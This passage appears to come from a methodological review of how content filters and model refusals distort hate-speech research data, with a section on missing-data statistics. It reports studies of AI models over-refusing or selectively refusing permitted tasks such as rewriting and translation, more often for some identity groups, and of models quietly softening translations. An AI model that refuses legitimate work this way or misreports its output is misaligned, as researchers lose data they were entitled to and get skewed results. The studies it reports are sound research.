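The highest false positive rate for any group came from the fourth dataset, ToxiGen, whose sentences were written by a language model. Google's rate there reached 99% for text about Jewish people and disability. The Jewish subset had 200 hateful and 200 acceptable sentences, and Google flagged 385 of the 400. Even if all 15 sentences that passed were acceptable, Google flagged 185 of the 200 acceptable ones (92.5%), so it barely separated them from the hateful ones.

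Google's categories might explain part of this. The service has categories for "religion and belief" and for health, so a high score could mean only that a sentence is about Judaism or illness. Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that best matched each dataset, which should limit the problem. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) found the same tendency under several choices of category in *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier audit of four of the services, but could not entirely rule out an error of their own. The 99% figure is best read as a warning about how one service handled one partly synthetic dataset.

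Such comparisons have a weakness, because texts about one group may be harder to judge than texts about another. The 2025 audit therefore also tested about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in their identity words. Words for most minorities raised the hate score compared with words for the corresponding majority. The effect was usually small and was most consistent for LGBTQIA+ people. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Words for Latinos often lowered the score. OpenAI's endpoint seemed the least biased in this test.

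### How far the systems disagree

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) suggests that a researcher who moves a project from one provider to another may lose a substantially different set of posts. Fasching and Lelkes built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates and had seven systems score them: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, as in "All college students are ruining our country". Most also had an ending that incited hostility or violence. Because every group appeared with the same phrases, differences in scores between groups could only come from the groups' names.

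On the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' averages had a standard deviation above 0.2. Sentences about Christians averaged 0.97 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.59 on Perspective. Those about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.42 on OpenAI's. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's endpoint flags text that scores about 0.40 or higher. Its average for "woke people" was close to that threshold, so small changes in wording could determine whether it flags a sentence.

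The systems agreed more about sexual orientation, gender and race than about education, class or interest groups. This is partly to be expected, because hate policies cover race and religion but usually not education or opinions about vaccines. A low score for an insult to "anti-vaxxers" therefore isn't necessarily a mistake.

About 380,000 of the sentences were positive or neutral. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's average exceeded 0.1 even for praise of blind people and white-collar workers. Fasching and Lelkes call these averages false positive rates, but an average score of 0.1 doesn't mean that the system flagged a tenth of the sentences. Some of the praise is also hard to classify, since a reasonable policy could well prohibit positive sentences about white nationalists.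 Mistral's endpoint scored these above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02.

The study measures disagreement between systems, so it can't show which one is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the two researchers are now comparing the scores with human judgments. They lost some data because Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs.

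### Flag rates on ordinary web text

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) uses real sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, to compare three open-weight guardrails with four filters that developers use to clean training data. The guardrails (Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard) are classifiers that anyone can download and run on a model's prompts and answers.

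All three guardrails flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people more often than sentences that mentioned cisgender people. The rates were 38% against 22% for Llama Guard, 48% against 33% for MD-Judge, and 68% against 44% for Qwen3Guard. They also flagged sentences that mentioned women more often than sentences that mentioned men (30% against 19% for Llama Guard). The largest gap was regional. Llama Guard flagged 96% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26% for other regions combined and 6.5% for Western Europe.

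These are flag rates, so the problem in the invented example applies here too. The comparison covered only sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged. One of those filters, a list of sexual vocabulary, had flagged 99% of the Central American mentions, so many of those sentences may have come from pornography or escort advertising, which the guardrails are supposed to catch.

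The researchers collected human judgments on 500 sentences. Two linguistics students would have kept 91% of the sentences that the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately over-represented cases on which the systems disagreed, so this figure may not hold for flagged text in general. The students were also deciding whether to remove a document, not whether it broke a particular provider's policy.

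### Why an identity word sets off a classifier

Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and in many hate-speech datasets the names of minorities appear mostly in abuse. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences in HateXplain with neutral words for minorities were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data could flag every sentence containing the word "Jews" and still be right most of the time. It would be wrong about the other 15%, where people mention Jews without hating them.

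To see whether commercial services rely on this shortcut, the team hid words in misclassified sentences and measured how the score changed. For OpenAI's endpoint, "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among the words that contributed most to false positives. For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 words or word clusters named an identity. One training-data filter in Stranisci and colleagues' study was a fixed list of slurs, mostly racial and misogynist, with no vocabulary about transgender people. It flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, whereas the guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often.

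False positives can also fall into different categories for different groups. In a revised version of their audit from 2025, Anigboro and colleagues found that text about disability was more likely to be flagged for self-harm or health, while text about non-Christian religions was more likely to be flagged for violence or hate. A researcher who studies disability and checks only the hate scores could therefore miss the reason for a block.

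Hartmann and colleagues also read 928 false positives from HateXplain and ToxiGen and sorted them by likely cause. Neutral or descriptive sentences that merely mention a group were the largest source for most services, making up 27% of OpenAI's errors in the sample, 36% of Microsoft's and 53% of Google's. Counter-speech, in which someone answers or condemns hate, accounted for 6% to 9%. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's errors and none of Google's. These shares depend on the two datasets, and a corpus of replies to racist posts would have far more counter-speech. They also thought that 2% to 13% of the false positives, depending on the service, were in fact hateful, so some of the measured errors are labeling errors.

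Reclaimed slurs are difficult even for systems that handle neutral mentions well. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave hate-speech scores between 0.86 and 1.0, while OpenAI's endpoint gave 0.02 to 0.14. Claude's scores were high because of the slur itself, an approach that can also flag people who have reclaimed the word. OpenAI's were low because the rest of the sentence was friendly, an approach that can miss a stranger who means the slur as an insult.

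Chance and Chang found that every system they tested on real posts did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Systems built for moderation were not clearly better than general models. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. A researcher probably can't fix this problem by explaining reclamation in the codebook, and a provider-side filter might never use the explanation.

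There is less evidence on quoted slurs. Hartmann and colleagues counted slurs and counter-speech among the causes, but had no separate category for slurs that the writer quotes. The posts that Chance and Chang used are labelled for context, and two of the labels, "quote" and "recollection", would fit the woman's account of the bus journey. The mechanism should be the same as for reclaimed slurs, since a classifier that reacts to the word will also react to it inside quotation marks, but how often this happens is still unknown.

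### Hate that the services miss

Because the filters rely on identity words, they also miss hateful text when the writer avoids the group's name or replaces it with a code word. On ToxiGen, where much of the hate is implied, Microsoft's service missed 64% of the hateful sentences and Perspective missed 75%. This happens with human-written text too. In the SBIC results in the table above, OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective each missed more than half of the hateful text.

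Pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" led services to pass hateful sentences. In the sample of missed hate that Hartmann and colleagues read, implied hate made up 19% to 28% of each service's errors, and sentences that paraphrased the target's name made up another 8% to 15%.

The services missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people especially often. Hartmann and colleagues had already found this for most of the services in their 2024 audit. They suspect that training datasets contain too few examples of hate against these groups, which would also explain why Latino identity words tended to lower the score in the swapping test. The services may miss the most hate against the groups whose ordinary posts they block least often.

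The results for disability show why a single ranking of groups would be misleading. Anigboro and colleagues found fewer false positives than average for disability in short comments, but more in OpenAI's results on longer texts. Google's service flagged almost every acceptable ToxiGen sentence about disability, while most other services let through many of the hateful ones. A researcher studying disability could lose too many records or hardly any, depending on the service and the kind of text.

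In a study of hate speech, a filter can remove neutral posts that name a group and leave coded insults in place. The remaining posts are then a skewed sample, even if the filter blocks only a few.

### What carries over to filters in generation APIs

None of the four audits tested the default filters applied to a labelling script's requests on Azure, Gemini or Claude, though the names make this easy to overlook. Microsoft's Content Moderator is a different product from the severity classifiers on Azure OpenAI. The "Anthropic" results in Anigboro and colleagues' audit are for Claude 3 Haiku with a moderation prompt, not the safety classifiers that now block requests to Claude. Google's text moderation service is separate from the Gemini filters, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint only scores text.

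How much text a filter blocks also depends on its threshold. The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure, is the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random acceptable one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 83%, yet it missed the three-quarters of hateful sentences that scored below its threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more acceptable text. Researchers therefore can't use a false positive rate measured at one threshold to predict how many posts Azure will block at medium severity. Google's service had an AUC of 52% on HateXplain, so changing its threshold would not have helped much.

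The audits also sent texts without instructions, which research prompts usually include. All of the audits used English texts. The three from 2024 and 2025 tested systems that providers may since have changed or retired, and one of those systems, Perspective, is being withdrawn.

Results from constructed sentences also may not carry over to ordinary posts, where context can strengthen or cancel the effect of a single word. But these sentences do resemble the prompts in many tests of bias in language models, which use the same kind of template and change only the group's name. If a filter reacts to the name, such a test could lose more prompts about one group than about another, which would distort its comparison of the groups.

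The finding that identity words raise scores is the most likely to apply to other filters. Several teams found this using different methods and systems from different companies, and any filter trained on similar data could have the same weakness. It's reasonable to expect some over-blocking of neutral text about LGBTQ people, Jews and Muslims, and of reclaimed slurs. The size of the effect for a given filter is unknown until someone measures it, and can't be inferred from the ratio of 2.19 for OpenAI's 2024 endpoint.

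Two 2026 studies recorded blocks by built-in filters, though neither aimed to compare groups. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemini's safety layer blocked about 1.1% of the inputs, 57 in one format and 64 in another, out of roughly 5,300 each. The rate was similar across countries but varied by topic. Counting only the blocks that the researchers could assign to a topic, the rate was highest for nudity, at about 4.8%, and close to zero for gambling and drugs. These figures are rough because the researchers could assign only 23 of the 64 blocks in the second format. Chou and colleagues did not break down their Azure blocks by the group that a post discusses.

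Researchers whose data has human labels can run the missing comparison themselves. They would send acceptable posts about each group through the filter they plan to use and count the blocks. They would need almost 700 acceptable posts per group to distinguish a false positive rate of 10% from one of 15%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

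## When the model is asked to write or rewrite the data

Researchers often ask language models for hateful text because existing collections cover some target groups far more than others. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among the short posts in HateXplain, the three most common target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled instances and the ten rarest for 2.7%. A detector trained on those posts learns from many examples about a few groups and almost none about the rest. A language model could, in principle, write a thousand examples about each group.

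Other projects generate stereotypes to test whether a model produces them more readily about some people than others. Some generate counter-speech to train systems that suggest replies to abuse. A request for counter-speech usually includes the hateful post being answered, so a filter may block the request even though the reply would be harmless.

Health researchers often have a model write patient data for privacy reasons, since an invented patient has no medical record to protect. Mori, Ignat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* that safety and privacy rules make it hard to obtain mental-health data that includes patients' race and gender.

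A blocked request for new text produces nothing for a human coder to label, so the filter and the model's training partly determine what the dataset contains.

### How equal requests become unequal records

Suppose a team requests 1,000 hostile sentences about Muslims and 1,000 about Christians to train a detector. Half of the model's drafts about each group are harsh and half are mild. The provider's filter blocks 20% of the mild drafts about either group, 80% of the harsh drafts about Muslims, and 40% of the harsh drafts about Christians. The team resubmits each blocked request up to twice, and the model writes a new draft each time.

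| Hypothetical counts | About Muslims | About Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harsh drafts that pass on the first attempt | 100 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Mild drafts that pass on the first attempt | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Records after one attempt | 500 | 700 |
| Records after three attempts | 875 | 973 |
| Harsh records after three attempts | 175 (20%) | 417 (43%) |

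The retries close about half of the gap in numbers, but 300 of the 375 sentences they add about Muslims are mild. If the team then draws 800 sentences per group at random, the groups are equal in size, but the dataset contains about 160 harsh sentences about Muslims and 343 about Christians.

This happens only if the filter reacts to the draft rather than the prompt, and if the draft changes between attempts. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests models on designing interactive stories, reports that some harmless requests succeeded when retried, but that Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5 classified four others as cyberattack content over several attempts.

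In *AssurAI*, Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) used retries on a larger scale. They built a Korean dataset for testing the safety of generative AI and sent its 1,160 image prompts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, repeating blocked prompts up to three times. About 40% remained blocked. Their results total only 625 scored images, or 54% of the prompts, so the loss may have been somewhat larger.

The losses also varied by prompt format. Prompts that posed a simple question left 268 images to score, while multiple-choice prompts left three. The average safety score for those three was 3.00 on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.97, which is wider than the scale. Lim and colleagues interpret this as strict safety enforcement rather than unstable model behavior. They may be right, but three images are too few to determine how the model handles multiple-choice prompts.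 Google's video model, Veo 2, blocked 15.8% of 430 prompts on a single attempt.

The team broke these results down by prompt format, not by protected group, and did not compare images from first attempts with images from later ones. Their study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the drift towards milder material in the invented example, though such a drift is reasonable to expect.

*Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, gives a clearer example of a provider's filter blocking most of one category. The classifier's developers used an OpenAI model on Azure to write training prompts about crime, sex and self-harm. They kept 340 prompts about crime and 272 about sex, after removing 12 model refusals from the latter. For self-harm, Azure's filter let through only 14 of 200 requests. The developers respected the block and filled the category by combining stock verbs,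 targets and contexts into sentences. The three categories then looked similar in size, but because the self-harm examples were built differently, a classifier could learn to recognise their stock sentence pattern instead of the subject.

### Selective refusal by group

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing the invented example. They took 800 harmful requests, such as one for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs, and left a blank for the group's name. They filled the blank in each with 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

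The researchers measured refusals by the model itself, not blocks by a provider-side filter. They sorted the replies into compliance, full refusals and partial refusals, in which the model did the task but added a disclaimer or an ethical comment. They found most of the full refusals by searching for stock phrases and had the model under test classify the remaining replies.

| | Refused most | Refused least |
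|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jews, followed by Muslims | Taoists |

No single sexual orientation drew the most refusals from every model, but all of the models complied most often with requests about heterosexual people. GPT-4o was an exception on gender, with no statistically significant differences between groups.

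The models refused many requests regardless of which group was named, so the differences between groups are easy to overstate. GPT-4o fully refused 430 of the 800 templates for all 21 nationalities. A researcher could have received text about some nationalities and not others only for the remaining 370. The test statistics imply a moderate link between gender and type of reply for Llama (a Cramér's V of about 0.33, where 0 is no link and 1 is a perfect one) and a weaker link between nationality and type of reply for GPT-4o (about 0.17).

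These were requests for abuse, so the developer wants the model to refuse them. Khorramrouz and Levy object that the models protect some groups more than others. This would leave a team building a hate-speech detector with fewer examples about the groups that the models protect most, including Jews and transgender people, who are frequent targets of real abuse.

Their test of Gemini's adjustable filter is harder to interpret. They ran the model with the filter off and with it set to block only text with a high probability of harm, and the overall mix of replies hardly changed. But the statistics for differences between groups roughly doubled with the filter on, from 293 to 622 for gender and from 839 to 1,615 for nationality. The filter may have widened the gaps, but each setting was run only once and the study had no separate category for blocks, so chance or a change in the model's own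 replies could also explain the increase.

### Rewriting and translating hateful text

When a model rewrites a post, the hateful words are already in the prompt, and the task may be to remove them. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to make hateful or offensive posts polite while keeping their meaning. The models refused about 3% to 32% of the posts, depending on the model and the dataset. Refusal rates were highest on HateXplain, which the team attributes to the many group names in its posts. These were again model refusals. The team also counted replies that did the task but added a moral lecture.

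For each kind of target, the team divided its share of the refused posts by its share of all posts, so a ratio above 1 means that the models refused such posts disproportionately often. The ratio averaged 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, 0.99 for disability and 0.81 for gender and sex. A rewritten corpus would therefore lose a larger share of its attacks on foreigners and religious groups than of its attacks on women. Khorramrouz and Levy found that models refused requests about transgender people more often than those about men or women, but this is compatible with the low ratio for gender because they compared particular groups within that category.

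The models also tended to refuse the more toxic posts, which supports the part of the invented example in which milder material survives. Swear words explained less of this than one might expect, since only about a fifth of the refused HateXplain posts contained any.

Some researchers remove refusals before they analyse rewritten text. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models edited people's posts, and some refused when a post was offensive. To avoid biasing their results, the researchers had another model check each reply twice and dropped the reply if either check identified a refusal. They also reported how often each model refused. Dropping refusals keeps them from being counted as edited posts, but the analysis still lacks edits of the offensive posts that models refused, so the findings describe how models edit the posts they don't refuse.

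Whether a model's reply is harmful depends as much on the task as on the text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* paired 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks and tested every combination on nine models, collecting 12,213 replies from each. On average, OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 51% of translations as harmful, compared with 40% of summaries and 7% of new posts on the same topic. The new posts were about a fictitious ethnic group, so the models had to produce any hostility themselves instead of repeating it.

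The text's subject also made a large difference. A text depicting graphic violence led to harmful output in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for a hateful text. A historian translating accounts of a massacre would probably get more of the original content back than a sociologist translating racist posts.

The researchers treat a harmful reply as a safety failure, but it may be a faithful translation for someone translating a hate-speech corpus. The other replies aren't all refusals. Some may be softened translations, and others may contain hostility that the endpoint missed, as audits of moderation services would lead us to expect. A softened translation is worse for a dataset than a refusal, because it looks plausible and nobody has a reason to check it.

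### Restoring the balance afterwards

A third of the requests for PersonaHate produced no usable text, but its 34 identity groups still ended up nearly equal in size. Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,285 variants of a request for each group, each in a positive and a negative version, and sent them all to eight models, for a total of 36,560 requests per group. The models returned the fewest usable texts about Jews (20,461, or 56%) and the most about men (25,961, or 71%).

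The share of prompts that got usable answers varied far more between models than between groups. It was 99.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3% for Claude 3 Haiku. Llama supplied about a fifth of the final corpus of 791,283 texts, and Claude about 2%. A dataset built from several models therefore consists mostly of text from the models that refuse least.

Six automated judges labelled the texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four agreed. For the training set, the team then sampled up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 non-hateful texts per group. Only heterosexual people (854) and atheists (872) had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts, and the team matched each with the same number of non-hateful ones. The models wrote plenty about both groups, but little of it was hateful, so these shortages had little to do with refusals. The judges found 5,515 hateful texts for Jews, more than for any other group,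 even though that group had the heaviest losses.

Training a Llama 3.1 8B detector on the balanced set raised its average F1 score, which reflects both missed hate and false alarms, from 70.7% to 78.4% on four outside benchmarks. But the equal counts don't show whether the surviving texts about Jews were milder than the ones the models declined to write, or whether more of them came from the permissive models.

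The paper gives the share of usable answers for each model and the total for each group, so readers can calculate how many texts each group lost. It doesn't break the results down by model and group together, so readers can't see which models refused which groups. The team searched for typical refusal phrases and deleted the matching answers, then used a second check that caught less obvious refusals. It did not count provider blocks separately from model refusals.

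Other projects also balance their categories after discarding examples. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), a test set for detecting harmful Chinese text, removed duplicates and model refusals from its synthetic examples and then sampled the same number from each category. The final counts therefore don't show which category lost the most examples.

Data written by a model can represent groups equally but omit a whole subject. In 2024 Mori and colleagues used GPT-3 to write 3,120 posts by imaginary people with depression, 780 for each of four racial groups. This data was far better balanced than the real survey used for comparison, which had 1,761 responses from white patients and 221 from Black patients. But none of the groups' posts mentioned suicide or self-harm, which come up in real accounts of depression. The researchers suggested that restrictions on the model may have been responsible, but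 they didn't test this. The prompts asked about the main source of stress, which may have steered the model towards work and money.

They had also tried ChatGPT, but its content filters would have forced them to change the prompt so much that it might have affected the results, so the filters influenced which model they studied. They advised against using their posts to supplement real patient data.

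### Filter, training or wording

If a project ends up with 500 texts about one group and 700 about another, researchers can't tell why from the counts alone. A provider-side filter may have blocked more requests about the first group, or the model may have declined more of them because of its training. The wording of the prompt can also produce the gap by making a block or a refusal more likely.

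Wording can greatly change how often a model refuses a request. Zhang and colleagues put the same kind of request to three commercial models in two wordings, with 3,400 prompts for each. GPT-4o mini refused 96% of the prompts in one wording and 30% in the other, while Claude 3 Haiku refused 100% and 88%. The gap of 15 percentage points between Jews and men in their data is small compared with the change for GPT-4o mini, so a difference between groups under one prompt may shrink, grow or disappear under another.

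*EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of questions hidden in stories, recorded provider blocks, connection failures and invalid answers separately. Filters blocked 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts, but the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 items that got through. Wording also mattered, since Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 items in one format but accepted some in another.

That benchmark does not compare protected groups. To find the cause of a gap between groups, researchers would need to log blocks separately, run the same model with its filter on and off, and repeat the requests in several wordings. Khorramrouz and Levy changed the filter setting and Zhang and colleagues changed the wording, but neither team counted blocks separately.

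## How missing records bias the results

A study can lose 30% of its records and still report the right answer, or lose 4% and get it badly wrong, depending on which records are missing. If a filter blocks hateful posts more often than other posts, the labeled posts will contain too little hate, and researchers won't be able to tell from the finished spreadsheet.

Many researchers drop incomplete records. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) cites an earlier finding that nearly 40% of top economics papers report missing data and that about 70% of those drop observations as a result. Whether this does harm depends on why the data are missing.

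### Three kinds of missing data

*The difference between missing completely at random and missing at random* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains the standard categories of missing data with medical records. Data are missing completely at random when the missing values are a random subset of all the values. *Recoverability of causal effects under presence of missing data* gives the usual example, a technical error that deletes entries from an electronic medical record. A dropped internet connection causes much the same kind of loss when a script is labelling data.

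Data are missing at random when the missing and recorded values differ, but other recorded variables fully explain the difference. For example, young, healthy patients tend to have low blood pressure, and they often have no reading on file because doctors have little reason to take one. Among patients of the same age and with the same heart health, though, those without a reading may have blood pressure similar to those with one. The term is confusing because the gaps in such a dataset don't look random.

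Data are missing not at random when missing values still differ from recorded ones among people who match on all the other recorded data. Statisticians also call this informative missingness. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's example, a doctor who sees that a patient is overweight is more likely to weigh them, so the chance that a patient's body mass index is recorded depends on the index itself.

*Is using multiple imputation better than complete case analysis* writes the first two conditions as equations. Let Y be the true value (here, whether a post is hateful), X the other recorded variables, and D = 1 if Y is missing.

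| Kind | Condition | Example from a labelling study |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Pr(D=1 given Y, X) = Pr(D=1) | The connection drops |
| Missing at random | Pr(D=1 given Y, X) = Pr(D=1 given X) | The filter blocks more posts about one group, whether or not they are hateful |
| Missing not at random | Pr(D=1 given Y, X) still depends on Y | The filter blocks hateful posts about a group more often than other posts about it |

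The second kind is fairly easy to repair. In the earlier example, 400 of the 1,000 posts about Muslims and 100 of the 1,000 about Christians were hateful, an overall share of 25%. A filter that blocks 30% of all posts about Muslims and 5% of all posts about Christians lowers the overall share to 22.7%. But the share within each group stays correct, so a researcher can recover the 25% by weighting the two groups equally again.

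Most blocked records in a hate-speech study are probably missing not at random, because the filter responds to what the researcher wants to measure. Hateful posts are therefore less likely to have a recorded value. Patient weights show the opposite pattern, since they are more likely to be on file for overweight patients.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals, slow connections and exceeded rate limits as causes of data that are missing completely at random. The results of *EnigmaForge* show why filter blocks and connection failures need separate treatment. Kimi K3 lost 157 of its 600 attempts to connection failures, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 155 of 600 to a provider's filter. The connection failures may be close to a random subset, whereas the filter blocked attempts because something in the text triggered a classifier.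 Even the connection failures might not be fully random, since long requests might time out more often.

Missing values are easier to recover in labelling studies than in medical ones, because a blocked post is still in the researcher's files, while nobody can go back and measure a patient's blood pressure on a day in 2014. Apart from outages, the filter acts on text, so the full text explains almost every block and, strictly speaking, the labels are missing at random given that text. This doesn't help with automatic correction, because hardly any two posts have the same text and posts above the threshold may never come back with a label. Given only the variables that researchers usually record, such as the group, the platform and the date, the labels are still missing not at random. Bhaskaran and Smeeth say it is impossible to test from a dataset whether values are missing at random, because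 the test would need the missing values, but in a labelling study researchers can obtain those values by having a person read the blocked posts.

### How block rates change the observed share

Let p be the true share of hateful posts, b1 the share of hateful posts that the filter blocks, and b0 the share of other posts that it blocks. Out of N posts, Np are hateful, and Np(1 − b1) of these get through. Of the other N(1 − p) posts, N(1 − p)(1 − b0) get through. If the model labels everything it receives correctly, N cancels out and the researcher observes:

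observed share = p(1 − b1) / [p(1 − b1) + (1 − p)(1 − b0)]

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 posts about each of two groups, A and B, and 10% of the posts in each set are hateful. The filter blocks 1% of the non-hateful posts about either group. It blocks 30% of the hateful posts about group A but only 5% of those about group B, perhaps because people insult group B in code words.

| | Group A | Group B |
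|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hateful posts blocked | 300 | 50 |
| Other posts blocked | 90 | 90 |
| Records lost | 390 (3.9%) | 140 (1.4%) |
| Posts labelled | 9,610 | 9,860 |
| Posts labelled hateful | 700 | 950 |
| Observed share of hateful posts | 7.3% | 9.6% |

The researcher would report that posts about group B are roughly a third more likely to be hateful, even though the true rates for the two groups are equal. A significance test would not reveal the mistake, because the false gap is almost six times its standard error and would look like overwhelming evidence of a difference. With 100,000 posts per group, the researcher would find the same false gap and be even more confident in it.

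The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the number of hateful posts per non-hateful post. The filter multiplies the true odds by (1 − b1)/(1 − b0), the ratio of the two pass rates. The bias therefore depends on this ratio, not on how many records are lost. The next table keeps the true share at 10% and varies the block rates.

| Hateful posts blocked | Other posts blocked | Records lost | Observed share |
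|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 10% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 30% | 1% | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

In the second row, the filter wrongly blocks ten times as many acceptable posts as in the third, yet the estimate is closer to the truth because over-blocking partly offsets the loss of hateful posts. In the last row, the estimate of hate is too high. This could happen if a classifier reacts to the names of groups and misses coded insults, a pattern that Hartmann and colleagues found in several moderation services. A researcher who knows only the total number of blocks can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

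Sending many posts in one request loses many more records but doesn't necessarily change the bias. Suppose the researcher shuffles the posts about group A, puts 20 in each request, and loses the whole request when any one of them triggers the filter. The chance that a request gets through is 0.961 to the power of 20, or 45%, so 55% of the records are lost instead of 3.9%. The observed share is still 7.3%, because hateful and acceptable posts are equally likely to be lost when another post in their request triggers the filter. But the researcher now knows much less about the missing posts, which makes the error harder to bound.

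All these block rates are invented, so the example can't say how large the bias is in published work.

### Worst-case bounds

A researcher who knows how many posts the filter blocked, but not how many of them were hateful, can still calculate the range of possible shares of hateful posts. If none of group A's 390 blocked posts were hateful, its share is 700 out of 10,000, or 7.0%. If all of them were, it is 1,090 out of 10,000, or 10.9%. For group B, the range is 9.5% to 10.9%. Both ranges contain the true share of 10%. Based on these ranges, group B's share could be up to 3.9 points higher than group A's or up to 1.4 points lower, so the researcher could not claim a difference between the groups.

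Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives such bounds from a basic rule of probability:

true share = (share among observed) × Pr(observed) + (share among missing) × Pr(missing)

Researchers can calculate every term from the data except the share among the missing posts, which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting that share to 0 and then to 1 gives the two bounds, and the distance between them equals the proportion of missing data. Collecting more posts doesn't narrow the range, because the filter will block more of them too. Manski argues that researchers should start from these bounds, because assuming that data are missing at random is rarely credible outside a well-run experiment. Social-media posts are the kind of observational data he means.

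The bounds are useful when little of the corpus is missing, and a filter may block only a few percent of it. A range of 7.0% to 10.9%, for example, still rules out most values. The bounds become useless when the loss is large, as in the example with 20 posts per request, where they would run from about 3% to 58%. Excessive width is the usual objection to them. The statistician William Cochran proposed a version for surveys, which can have many non-respondents, in the 1950s and later gave up on it for this reason.

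Researchers can narrow the range of possible results if they record why each label is missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) studied a survey of HIV in rural Malawi in which some people had no test result. Some had moved away, probably for reasons unrelated to HIV. Others were in hospital or refused to answer, which might have been related to HIV. By treating only the second type as informative, and using the fact that an infected person stays infected, the paper cut the width of the range by more than half.

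Researchers can separate timeouts from blocks in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 of the posts about group A time out at random before the filter checks them, and the filter then blocks 351 of the remaining 9,000 at the same rates as before. The model labels 630 posts as hateful. If the script saved every failure as a blank, the researcher has 1,351 unexplained gaps, and the bounds on the share of hateful posts are 6.3% and 19.8%. If it saved the error codes in one extra field, the researcher can exclude the timeouts and calculate the bounds from the 9,000 posts that reached the filter. This range is again 7.0% to 10.9%, less than a third as wide as the range without error codes.

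Worst-case bounds allow for missing labels but not for wrong ones. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the language model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was exactly the true share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. These errors cancelled out, so a researcher who checked only the total would not have noticed them. If a filter then removed some of the hateful tweets, the errors would no longer cancel, and the true share could fall outside the bounds.

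### A small loss in the TikTok audit

*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* is one of the few studies that calculated worst-case bounds for its own blocks. Two researchers in Milan set up accounts in France, Italy and Sweden for imaginary users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40. They collected 36,971 videos by scrolling and by searching for harmful topics, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each video in a sample was harmful. In the main version, the model received eight still frames, the caption and a transcript for each video.

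Gemini blocked about 1.1% of the inputs, and the blocks were concentrated in the most explicit material. Nudity had the highest block rate, followed by sexually suggestive content (about 2.6%), shocking content (0.7%) and disordered eating (0.5%). The researchers conclude that they underestimated how common the most explicit content is. An underestimate is likely, because a video blocked for nudity would usually have counted as harmful.

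The percentages by topic are less reliable than the conclusion because they rest on 23 blocks. The researchers identified a video's topic by the search term, so they left out the other 41 blocked videos in the main version, which came from scrolling. A few more blocks in one topic would change its rate noticeably. The search term is also a rough guide to what a video shows. One of the three searches for nudity was "underwear", which presumably returns some ordinary clothing videos.

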